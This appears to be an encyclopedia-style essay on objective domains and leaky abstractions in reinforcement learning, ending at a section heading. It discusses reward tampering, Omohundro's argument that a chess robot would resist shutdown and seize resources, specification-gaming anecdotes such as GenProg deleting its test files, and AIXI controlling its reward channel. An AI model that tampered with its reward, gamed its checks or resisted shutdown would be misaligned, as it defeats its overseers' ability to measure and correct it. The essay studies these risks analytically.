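# The domain of an agent's objective and leaky abstractions in reinforcement learning

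## What it means for an objective to have a domain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using numerical scores for what happens. An objective is a rule that assigns these scores, and its domain is the set of things it scores. The domain of a chess program's objective might be positions on an abstract board, the outcomes of real games on a particular computer, or the entries in a file of results. Objectives with these different domains usually give the same scores, because a won position, a won game and a recorded win normally occur together. The scores can differ when something happens that the rules of chess don't cover, such as an edit to the file.

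Designers usually intend a system to score one set of states, called the intended domain, but the system they build may score a different set. This mismatch matters for safety because a system whose score depends on the state of a computer can raise the score by acting on the computer. Some people object that a program built for a game cannot have aims outside the game, which is a claim about the domain of the program's objective.

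### Agents, environments and reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, divides the world into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes the environment's current condition, and selects an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. In current systems, the policy is usually a trained neural network. An episode is one bounded run of the task, such as a single game, and the agent's goal is to maximize the average total reward per episode.

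A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes this loop precisely. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. Real systems often do not meet this requirement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the agent often does not observe the full true state and may then need a memory or a running estimate of what it cannot observe.

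The textbook's recycling robot shows how small such a description can be. The robot collects empty cans in an office, and its MDP has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and having to be rescued with a flat battery earns a reward of −3. Searching on a high battery leaves it high with probability α and low otherwise. Searching on a low battery leaves it low with probability β and drains it otherwise. The only other parameters are the average numbers of cans collected by searching and by waiting. Seven transitions can occur in this model, and they are the domain of the expected-reward function. The model doesn't represent the office or the people in it. If the robot mistook a colleague's unfinished drink for an empty can, it would still receive the usual reward of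 1.

A reward function is different from a utility function, although people often use the terms interchangeably. The reward function produces the number that a learning algorithm uses to change or choose behaviour. For example, when an action leads to low reward, the algorithm may change the policy so that it selects a different action next time. An agent's choices maximise the expected value of its utility function, or can be described as doing so. A program that learned from one reward function may make choices that fit a different utility function. Both functions have domains, which can also differ.

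Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward a chess agent only for winning (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for everything else), because an agent rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when that loses the game. This advice specifies which feature of a chess game to score, but not where the program should detect a win. It could use a position in memory, the finished game or a line in a log.

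### Leaky abstractions

An abstraction is a simplified description of a system that omits its physical implementation. The software developer Joel Spolsky described how abstractions fail in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), an essay on his website Joel on Software. His main example is TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email across the internet. TCP is designed to deliver messages intact, but it runs on top of IP, a protocol that can lose pieces of a message, corrupt them or deliver them out of order. TCP checks what arrived, resends missing pieces and restores the order, so a program using it experiences at most a slower connection. But if the network cable is severed, resending does not help and the message never arrives. Spolsky drew his law from cases like this: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

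Some of the leaks he describes affect only speed. Two database queries can be logically equivalent while one takes thousands of times longer. Other leaks change the result. In one of his examples, users keep their email-forwarding instructions in home directories on a remote disk. When the disk's server goes down, the mail software finds no instructions, and incoming messages don't reach their intended destination. It had seemed sound to treat a remote file like a local one, and to rely on a forwarding file to forward mail, when each abstraction was considered separately.

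*Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a weblog reply posted four days later, objected that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, and so cannot fail. If the implementation does not conform to the abstraction, the implementation is wrong. If it conforms but still lacks the desired effect, somebody chose the wrong abstraction. The correction is fair and useful. A leak is a mismatch between a description and a machine, and an engineer can repair either. A designer worried about a chess program's result file can lock the file or include it in the description of the task.

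Users run into the leaks Spolsky describes by accident. Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because the learning algorithm searches for whatever raises a score. This search has some tendency to find any leak that raises the score and that the program can reach.

### Agency as a leaky abstraction

Sutton and Barto call the MDP "a considerable abstraction" of goal-directed learning, since it reduces all the detail of sensors, memory and motors to three signals (states, actions and rewards). They count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and joints. It also includes the computation of reward, although in a physical machine that presumably takes place inside the body, because reward defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The textbook adopts this as a convention, but on a running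 computer it can be false, because wiring and file permissions determine whether the agent can change how its reward is computed.

In *False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger claimed that the notion of agency implicit in reinforcement learning is a leaky abstraction, and that this leak causes the problems of embedded agency (those that arise because an agent is physically part of the environment it acts on). He compared it to a more familiar false assumption, that training examples are independent draws from one unchanging source. He observed that this assumption causes little trouble in most research because researchers enforce it trivially, by fixing a dataset and sampling from it at random. He wanted research on how to enforce such assumptions, and experiments in settings where they can break, to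 study what happens when they do. The post offers a diagnosis and a research proposal in a few short assertions, with no experiment or proof, so support for its claims has to come from elsewhere.

Much of that support is in the work on embedded agency itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the problem through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed inputs into. Her own decision is one more fact about the world, and the world is too big for her to model in detail. She is made of the same sort of parts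 as everything around her, so she can change herself, and things around her can change her too.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic." Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that a short program can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as treating its policy as fixed, so that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. This leads to the anvil problem, in which an agent that models itself as standing outside the world cannot represent that an anvil dropped on its hardware would stop it from computing. A commenter raised this problem under Krueger's post, and Krueger accepted it as roughly what he meant.

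Theorists have made some of these problems precise. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers an AIXI whose environment contains another AIXI. The second AIXI is not computable in the required sense, so the environment falls outside the class that AIXI considers, and guarantees that assume it is in that class no longer apply. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models an agent as an automaton inside its environment and proves that the size of its internal state space limits its capacity. These results show that the assumption of a clean boundary between agent and environment is false in ways that matter to the theory of idealised agents. They do not establish how often this makes a difference to trained programs, which is an empirical question.

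Embeddedness is distinct from the domain of an objective. A chess program on a laptop is embedded, since it occupies memory and draws current, but its objective may score only abstract positions. Conversely, Alexei could sit outside his game and care mainly about the electricity bill.

### A formal picture of a leak

A little notation makes the word "leak" exact. It is an explanatory device and simplifies a good deal. Let x be the complete physical state of a machine and its surroundings, and let f be a map that reads the task state off x. For chess, f takes the contents of some memory cells and returns a position. Let W(x, a) be the physical state that results when the machine carries out action a, and let T(s, a) be the state that should follow from s according to the rules of the task. The abstraction holds, for that state and action, if

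f(W(x, a)) = T(f(x), a).

The left side is the position f gives after the machine acts, and the right side is the position that follows under the rules from the one f gave before the action. A leak occurs when the two sides differ. If chance is involved, each side is a probability distribution over results. Suppose the program advances its king's pawn two squares. Normally the memory changes, f gives a board with the pawn on its new square, and this matches the rules. If the power fails halfway through the write, f may give a board where that pawn appears twice or not at all, while the rules still put one pawn on the new square.

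The theory of computation has a closely related picture. *When does a physical system compute?* (2013) distinguishes computers from other physical systems using a map from physical states to abstract ones, such as the convention that a high voltage means 1 and a low voltage means 0. According to the summary of this theory in *Physical Computing* (2022), a system computes when evolving its abstract description gives the same result as letting the system evolve and then describing it. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) allows a small margin of error between the two results and treats bringing them into agreement as debugging, which includes checking how people load data into the machine and read its output.

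Reinforcement learning has its own version, the MDP homomorphism, which *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) credits to Ravindran and Barto in 2001. It maps a detailed MDP to a simplified one and must preserve transition probabilities and rewards. The optimal values are then the same in both, and an optimal policy for the simplified MDP, translated back, is optimal for the detailed one. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an exact abstraction also preserves the values of policies in general.

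An agent loses nothing by planning in a simplified world if the match is exact, but the match must hold for every state and every action. For a chess program that can also write to a disk, this includes disk writes. A designer who has checked ten million legal games has checked the equation only for legal moves. The theorem gives no assurance about the program's other actions, though they won't necessarily cause problems.

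### Three choices for a chess program

In an invented example, a chess program in the middle of a game has three options. It can play on, which wins 60% of the time. It can take memory from another program on the same computer and then play on, which lets it search more deeply and win 80% of the time. Or it can stop playing and overwrite the file that holds the result, in which case it never wins, but the file shows a win 90% of the time. A win scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so the expected score is the probability of a win. The file is accurate unless the program overwrites it.

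| Option | Win inside a model of the rules | Win in the real game | Win in the result file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play on | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Take memory, then play | no entry | 80% | 80% |
| Overwrite the result file | no entry | 0% | 90% |

If the program evaluates its objective inside a model of the rules of chess, which contains only positions and legal moves, then taking memory and writing to a file receive no value because neither is a move. The program keeps playing. If the objective is defined over the real game's outcome, taking the memory is the best option, at 80%, and overwriting the file has zero value because a false entry does not win the game. If the objective is defined over the recorded result, overwriting is the best option, at 90%. Researchers call this reward tampering, which means raising reward by changing the process that computes or reports it.

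If overwriting worked only 75% of the time, the program that scores the file would take the memory instead. The program that scores the real game makes the same choice, so an observer could mistake one for the other.

Both unorthodox options involve leaks, but of different kinds. Taking memory leaves every piece on its square, so a step-by-step check of the equation on board positions finds no error. The mismatch appears only over the whole game. A description that treats the player as a fixed thing outside the board predicts a win 60% of the time, but the machine wins 80% of the time. This is Spolsky's leak in performance. It is also a small example of Krueger's complaint, because the description is wrong about the agent. Overwriting breaks the equation if f reads the result from the file, because f then returns a win where the rules give none. If f reads the result from the board, the equation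 holds, and the false record is harmless to any objective that does not use it.

The example also separates three things that are easy to confuse. A planning agent picks, from the options it considers, the action a that maximises

Σ M(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes o. M is the agent's world model, its own representation of how its actions change what happens, and it supplies the probability of each outcome. U is the objective, and its domain is the set of outcomes it can score. The physical reach of the agent's actions, meaning what its outputs can in fact bring about, is not in the formula at all. It is a property of the machine and whatever the machine has a connection to.

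Each of the three can vary while the others stay the same. If the program that scores the result file has a world model without files or memory, it plays on at 60%, though overwriting the file would score 90%. A program can also learn to overwrite the file without a world model. Sutton and Barto distinguish methods that plan with a model from model-free methods, which learn by trial and error alone. A model-free program that happened to overwrite the file during training, and got a recorded win for it, would become more likely to do it again. If the first program instead has an accurate world model but the file is locked, it takes the memory. Its objective still covers the file, so its decent behaviour under the lock is weak evidence about what its objective scores. Finally, if the program that plans inside the rules has full administrator rights, it still plays on, but a long search may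 fill the disk and crash the neighbouring program, an effect that neither its model nor its objective represents.

This arithmetic doesn't determine which of the three programs engineers actually build. People who doubt that a chess program could ever behave like Steve Omohundro's imagined chess robot, which resists being switched off, are thinking of the first program, and the example supports their view of that program.

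Whether an objective covers too much or too little depends on what its designers intended. If they meant it to score games of chess as the rules define them, the objective over real outcomes covers more than they intended, because it scores wins in the physical world however they came about, including by taking another program's memory. The objective over the file instead covers entries that correspond to wins as long as nobody interferes. But most designers, if asked, would also want the other programs on the computer to keep running. By that standard all three objectives cover less than intended, since none of them gives a different score when another program crashes. The objective over real outcomes is therefore both too wide and too narrow, because it gives the program a reason to take memory that another program is using and no reason to leave it any.

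## Whether a game-playing program can act outside its game

### Omohundro's chess robot

The best-known claim that a game-playing program could be dangerous comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro opens the paper by claiming that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being shut down, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

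In a talk on the paper, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro starts by defining an intelligent system broadly, as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. A later post, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), gives the chess robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so the function gives a very low value to any future in which someone pulls the plug, and the robot prefers actions that prevent it. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, the function favours killing the roboticist, because it includes no penalty for murder. Extra computing power would also bring more wins,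 as would money for chess books and tutors, so the function favours breaking into computers and robbing banks. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. His remedy is to build systems with cooperative goals and to surround them with laws and enforcement.

The robot can have a reason to resist being unplugged if its utility function counts future games. Suppose it plays ten games a day and wins six of them, and its utility function adds up wins over the next hundred days. If it lets someone unplug it tonight, it expects no further wins. If it spends tomorrow blocking access to the socket, with a 50% chance of success, it expects 0.5 × 99 × 6 = 297 wins. But if the function counts only the game in progress, and the roboticist always waits for a game to end before unplugging the robot, then being unplugged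 doesn't change its utility, so it has no reason to block the socket.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to a conditional: if a system aims to play good chess, and plays none once it is off, it should try to stay on. The conditional is hard to fault, but a chess robot would try to stay on only if several other conditions held. Its utility function must score real games over a long future. Its world model must contain the plug and predict that no games follow once someone pulls it. The robot also needs some action that affects the plug or the person, and it must choose actions by comparing expected scores. Omohundro stated some of these conditions, requiring that the system act in the world and have at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions.

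Omohundro also argued that powerful systems would end up meeting these conditions even if their first versions did not. An agent with circular preferences (say, for Memphis over New York, New York over Chicago, and Chicago over Memphis) can spend its money travelling in circles without ever improving its position. He expected a system that can inspect and rewrite itself to remove such flaws, and so to converge on maximising expected utility. But a program's preferences can be fully consistent and still cover only chess positions.

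Omohundro warned that defining a chess robot's utility function on the internal register that counts its wins would give the robot a reason to increase the count without playing. He recommended defining the function by what people want to happen in the world. The robot would then have no reason to falsify the count, but it would still have a reason to avoid being unplugged, because it can't win real games without power.

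### Goals and search spaces

Jan Broersen rejected the whole line of argument in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on the blog of the research project REINS. He held that existing programs do not have goals. People define a search space, the set of possibilities a program goes through, and write an algorithm to go through it. The goal of winning belongs to the people. Broersen was willing to talk of a program's goals as a convenience, which philosophers call taking the intentional stance. His main objection was that such a goal has meaning only relative to the search space for which its designers defined it, which for a chess program is the game of chess. He considered it impossible by definition for more computing power to lead the program to pursue a win by stepping outside the game, because its goal does not apply to anything there.

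He then considered programs whose search space contains more than chess moves. He argued that bringing these up begs the question, because anyone who gives a chess program a wider range of strategies should expect it to find the ones Omohundro describes. People who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, he wrote, should not be surprised when it kills its opponent.

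This is a large concession, since Omohundro's robot is a program of that kind. The two men disagree little about any particular machine, as the formula from the previous section shows. In that formula, a planning agent picks the action a that maximises Σ M(o | a) · U(o). In a conventional chess engine, the actions are legal moves, the world model M follows the rules, and the objective U scores won, drawn and lost positions. The engine has no action that blocks a socket, and U does not score the machine's loss of power. A faster computer lets the engine examine more positions of the same sort. Broersen is right about this engine. In Omohundro's robot, the actions include moving an arm, M covers sockets and people, and U counts games that really take place. Omohundro's conclusion follows for that robot, and Broersen does not deny it.

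The drone example is slightly misleading, because weapons alone would not make a drone dangerous to a chess opponent. If its chess software scores only positions and its targeting software scores only combatants, nothing connects the opponent's death with winning. The drone would also need an objective that covers real games and a model in which the opponent's death wins the game rather than causing it to be abandoned.

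One of the two remaining disagreements is whether a program that considers only chess moves could turn itself into something like Omohundro's robot. In his talk, Omohundro predicted that an intelligent machine would treat any barrier to rewriting its own code as a problem to solve. Broersen has the stronger argument here, because a machine can treat such a barrier as a problem only if it already compares rewriting its code with leaving it alone, and a program that compares only chess moves never does.

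The other concerns whether a designer's definition of the search space also describes the machine. Broersen treated neural networks and evolutionary methods as different ways of finding good strategies within the same game. In these methods, the finished program searches over moves, while the training algorithm searches over possible programs by running candidates on a computer and recording how well they do. The rules of chess determine what the search over moves contains, but what the search over programs rewards also depends on the computer, because the computer affects the recorded results.

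### A tree search that runs out of memory

Commenters raised the same issue under a post about coherence arguments by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Coherence arguments, such as Omohundro's about circular preferences, claim that a capable agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility. One commenter pointed out that chess and Go programs had become superhuman and found plans that people could not, yet nobody had seen one try to kill other processes (running programs) on the same computer to free up resources and play better. The commenter said that a theory that could not explain this did not sound very useful. According to another comment, a tree search would never find the option of killing other processes, although an evolutionary algorithm might.

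A reply then described how a tree search could do exactly that. It took the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero uses a neural network to guide a tree search, which follows possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. The story goes as follows:

1. The search stores the positions it examines, and their number grows exponentially. At 30 legal moves per position, a rough figure for chess, looking four moves ahead produces 810,000 final positions, and looking six ahead produces 729 million. At 100 bytes each, the larger set needs about 73 gigabytes.
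2. Programmers normally limit the memory that a search can use. But a programmer may forget the limit, or may limit the wrong quantity, such as the depth of the tree instead of the total number of positions.
3. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system usually ends some process to free up space. It doesn't always end the process that caused the shortage. The commenter had seen Linux kill useful programs and spare the one that had gone haywire.
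4. The search can now use the freed memory to examine more positions, so its evaluations become more accurate.
5. The network influences whether the search goes wide or deep, and training adjusts the network towards accurate predictions and more wins. Over many games it could learn to search very widely early on, until the operating system ends other programs, and to use the extra memory for the rest of the game.

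The network needs only a tendency to search widely early in the game and a training process that strengthens this tendency because it leads to better results. The network never represents another program. It may not even represent memory, although the commenter suggested that the complexity of a position could serve as a rough clue to how much memory the search has used so far.

The commenter was unsure whether this would work in AlphaZero itself, where the benefit might look like noise, and thought it more likely in variants where the network controls the growth of the tree directly. It would also fail if the search examined a fixed number of positions per move, because free memory would then make no difference. Something must also keep restarting the other programs after they are shut down. Otherwise, every later game has the extra memory however the network searches, and training stops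 favouring the wide search. When a program plays against itself, both sides may benefit from the same freed memory. The advantage could also be small. If searching widely raised the win rate from 50% to 52%, it would take about 5,000 games with each strategy before the difference reached twice its standard error. That is feasible for programs that play millions of games in training, but the scenario requires many things to go wrong together, and the commenter offered no case in which they had.

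The commenter who had asked about killing processes drew a different conclusion from the story. The problem depends on how the program grows its tree and how the operating system manages memory, and a programmer who considered those details could prevent it by capping the program's memory use. A theorem about utility maximisers would not lead the programmer to consider them. Even a formal proof that the source code is correct would not rule out the problem if memory management happens at a lower level of the system. The commenter thought an hour with the source code was worth five hours of philosophy, and wanted AI safety researchers to write a checklist of failure modes for programmers.

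A cap is a fair answer to the memory story, and it works whether or not the program has goals. But proposing one means accepting that a chess program can affect things outside chess, since the cap would otherwise be unnecessary.

David Krueger, who had called agency itself a leaky abstraction, thought in the same discussion that chess programs are either not fully goal-directed or limited in their understanding of the world or in their rationality. It seemed intuitively easy to him to build an agent that optimises only within an ontology that its designers supply. An ontology here is the set of things an agent uses to represent the world, which for chess means pieces, squares and moves. But he did not think that anyone understood such agents well, and he considered Stuart Armstrong's and Tom Everitt's work on them underappreciated. Another commenter doubted that specifying an ontology is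 much easier than specifying the right objective, citing a machine that maximises the amount of diamond in the physical universe. Nobody knows how to write down what such a machine should count. The reply was that programmers can hard-code the whole imaginary universe of chess, which is not feasible for diamonds. That seems right, and it suggests that supplying an ontology is easy mainly for tasks that require no knowledge of the physical world.

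Krueger also questioned what the lack of examples proves, since the algorithms may need more time to produce such behaviour than anyone has given them. Another participant asked whether Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, would behave this way if it ran for long enough, and by what mechanism. It is hard to think of one, because a program that doesn't change as it plays is the same program after a million games. Krueger's point therefore applies only to programs that are still learning.

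### Selection without representation

Training can reward effects that appear nowhere in the description of the task, because it acts on results that a physical system produces. For a policy π, let J_task(π) be the average score that π would get if everything happened as the task description says, and let J_machine(π) be the average score that the computer actually records. Then

J_machine(π) = J_task(π) + L(π),

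where L(π) is whatever difference leaks make to the score. The training algorithm has access only to the left side. Suppose one policy would win 60% of its games under the rules and triggers no leak, while another would win only 50% but gains 15 percentage points from a leak. The recorded scores are 60% and 65%, and the algorithm favours the policy that is worse at the game.

A simple learning rule shows why representation is unnecessary. After the program takes action a in state s and receives total reward R, the rule changes the network's parameters θ by

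Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s),

where α sets the size of the step and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes action a more likely. A larger reward therefore strengthens the action more. R is just a number, and the rule has no term for how the reward came about. The program needs no idea of the cause either. It only has to take the action often enough for the reward to have an effect. This also explains why most game programs show nothing of the kind. If none of the policies that come up in training triggers a leak, or if the leak does not raise the score, there is nothing to select.

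The clearest examples come from older work in evolutionary computation. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate designs with a fitness function, keeps the better ones, and makes the next generation from them with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such algorithms surprising the people who ran them. It presents 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions, so it shows that such surprises happen but not how often.

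In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most students submitted conventional search programs. One entry was a neural network, shaped by an evolutionary algorithm, that took the board as input and gave the coordinates of a move as output. Its output units used an exponential function to cover a wide range of coordinates, so an internal value of 14 became a coordinate of about 1.2 million. The algorithm converged on networks that immediately made a move extremely far away. This won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. If an opponent stored its board as a square grid with one byte per cell, a move a million cells out in each direction would require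 about a terabyte.

The leak was in the opponents' programs, which represented an infinite board on computers with finite memory. The fitness function recorded wins, and a crash counted as a win. In terms of the three-choice chess example, the function scored real outcomes of matches rather than positions on the board. The network's only input was the board, so it had no information about memory or its opponents' code. It had a habit that won matches, and nothing in the account suggests that it would have looked for another way to crash an opponent whose program could handle the move.

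A leak can ruin a training run even when selection does not favour the program that triggers it. Lehman and colleagues also describe a case of this, which resembles overwriting a result file. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them, scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates had perfect scores although they were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted the text files, and the scoring code gave every candidate full marks when the files were missing. The candidate that deleted them therefore gained no advantage over its peers, but selection could no longer separate good repairs from bad ones.

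These accounts give mixed evidence on whether leaks can be dealt with by fixing implementation details. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures in the early 1990s, and some of them swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, which exploited errors in how the simulator calculated fast motion. After he fixed such bugs, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The GenProg researchers also got working repairs in the end. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model had failed to rule out. They corrected the model, but the next search found excellent results that violated a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration. A memory cap is a good fix for the leak it addresses, but a search that keeps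 running may find another that nobody has thought of.

### Circuits that used their surroundings

The tic-tac-toe and GenProg cases happened entirely inside computers. In two experiments with evolved electronics, selection produced circuits that relied on physical effects the experimenters had not included in any description of the circuit.

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson described how he evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with cells that software can configure and connect in different ways. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It had no clock or off-chip components, and each cell passed on a signal within a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the tones varied. The evolutionary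 algorithm kept a population of 50 configurations. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference in average output voltage between the two tones. The experiment took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts as the tone changed.

Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed by holding cells at constant values and checking whether performance fell. Only 32 of the 100 cells affected performance. Several of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, and holding one of them constant badly degraded the circuit even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. He suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but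 began to make errors when he warmed the chip beyond that range with a light bulb or cooled it below the range by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the best configuration onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another member of the population performed almost perfectly there.

The manufacturer designed the chip's groups of transistors to behave as logic gates, and digital designers avoid any arrangement in which they don't. Thompson observed that this intention does not constrain evolution, which uses whatever the transistors happen to do. The digital description was therefore a leaky abstraction of his circuit. His objective was still sound, because he wanted a physical chip that could tell two tones apart, and evolution produced one using a fitness function that measured voltages on a physical chip.

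In the other experiment, the score leaked as well. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. The transistors were on a board whose programmable switches could connect them in any combination. The fitness function rewarded a steady frequency close to the target of 25 kHz. Early trials had shown that random circuits almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even if it was only noise. He ignored frequencies below 60 Hz so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains would not be counted as oscillation. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target.

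Some other circuits had high scores but did not oscillate stably when the researchers examined them with an oscilloscope. They seem to have amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals were steady enough over each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance the circuits needed. Layzell had guarded against interference from the mains, but the radio signals came in at frequencies he had not excluded.

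Even some of the oscillators that worked depended on equipment nearby. One group stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the mains supply was extensively filtered. In earlier experiments, circuits had relied on the oscilloscope that Layzell used to observe them, because it happened to provide a path to ground.

A transistor circuit like this one has no world model and doesn't compare plans. It scored well because radio waves were present when Layzell measured it, and later generations inherited its arrangement. The experiment shows that a design can interact physically with things outside its designers' description of it, even if it has no aim. It doesn't support the idea that the circuit would protect the computers that emitted the radio waves, or look for another source if someone switched them off.

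Bird and Layzell's conclusion partly supports Broersen. They argued that a simulation could practically never have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit. A closed space does exclude anything its designer leaves out, such as the laboratory's radio waves. But agents can still exploit errors in the program that implements the space, as Sims's swimming creatures did in their simulator.

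### Goals and bounded tasks

None of this settles whether a trained chess program has goals. *Chess bots do not have goals*, an online forum post, argues that it does not. After training, a chess bot receives no reward for winning or feedback for losing. It does not need to track whether successive boards come from the same game. It doesn't object to an opponent's illegal moves, set traps for weaker opponents or seek out more games. Training never rewarded these behaviours, so a deeper network or longer training would not produce them. The post accepts that the bot optimises winning, or something close to it, among legal moves. But many utility functions rank legal moves the same way and differ on everything else, and only a few of them amount to trying to win in the real world.

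This argument improves on Broersen's version because it rests on a claim about what training rewards, which evidence could overturn, rather than on a definition. The memory story shows where it could fail. The writer says that any part of the network that deals with the real world is wasted because it doesn't help choose moves. That is true as long as nothing outside the game affects results. But if freeing memory wins games, a tendency to free memory is useful, though it would still fall well short of a desire to win.

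The post disputed a claim in *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that chess bots have goals. MIRI is a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. In the comments, the post's writer added that many people believe even a chess bot would become dangerous with enough optimisation. A MIRI staff member who had worked on the essay replied that they had never heard anyone express this belief. They said the essay used chess to show that a program can pursue one end over a long series of moves. In their view, chess programs do pursue goals, but are safe because they have so few possible outputs. Someone could list every combination of a piece and a square in advance and check that none is liable to kill everyone. Nobody can do this for a general system, which has far too many possible outputs.

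The check works for the danger the staff member had in mind, but it is less informative about smaller harms because it lists a program's outputs and not their effects. Each move of the tic-tac-toe network was only a pair of coordinates, and its effect on an opponent depended on how the opponent's program stored the board. The original poster had a different objection, that the narrowness of the training environment matters more than the number of outputs. A language model trained to play chess might become good at it without acquiring any wish to win, even though it can output any text.

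In another online discussion, a participant suggested that what matters is how bounded the task is. In this participant's view, AlphaZero could far surpass any human at Go without ever trying to break out into the physical world for more computing power. With enough computation it might stumble on a sequence of moves that crashes the program, but crashes would probably appear long before anything like an escape from its virtual machine, and both might require too much computation to matter. The participant asked how much less bounded a task can become before the program stops focusing on it, and how general a system people could build by combining programs that do stay focused. The tic-tac-toe network's task was less bounded than a chess engine's in one respect, since its board had no edge, and that was enough for it to crash other programs. The language models that later tampered with a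 chess game had a far less bounded task, because they could run commands on the computer that hosted the game.

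## Observations, models and world states as inputs to a utility function

In the formula Σ M(o | a) · U(o), an outcome o can be a number that arrives on a wire, everything the agent will observe, a state of the agent's own model, or a state of the outside world. If an agent can interfere with its wires or cameras, its behaviour depends heavily on which of these its utility function takes as input.

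### Reward through an input channel

The utility function of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, takes only the reward that the agent receives. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), write AIXI's decision rule in a form that also covers other agents. Let h be the history of actions and observations so far, ha the same history followed by action a, and hao that history followed by observation o. AIXI picks the action with the highest value V(ha), where

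V(ha) = Σ ξ(o | ha) · V(hao)

V(h) = w · u(h) + max V(ha).

The first line averages over the observations that could follow the action, weighted by their probabilities. The second adds the utility of the history so far to the value of the best next action. Applying the two lines in turn evaluates the future step by step, assuming the agent will choose the best action at every later step. The weight w is 1 up to a fixed number of steps ahead and 0 after that.

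The probabilities come from ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|). The sum is over every program q that outputs the observations in h when given the actions in h, and |q| is the program's length in bits. Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so if it predicts a reward next and the longer one predicts none, AIXI gives the reward a probability of 80%. No computer can run AIXI, because the sum covers infinitely many programs.

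The remaining term, u(h), is the utility. Each observation consists of a reward between 0 and 1 and some other information, and u(h) is the latest reward. AIXI can therefore model a whole world, but its utility depends only on that one number. Suppose an operator presses a button that sends a reward of 1 whenever AIXI wins a game of chess. If AIXI can short-circuit the button, the resulting history has the same utility as one in which it won. According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued earlier than Ring and Orseau that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

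Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as a model of Alexei, who stands outside his video game, and AIXI cannot represent damage to its own hardware. But its rewards come from the environment, and the programs it considers include environments in which certain actions raise the reward.

### The delusion box

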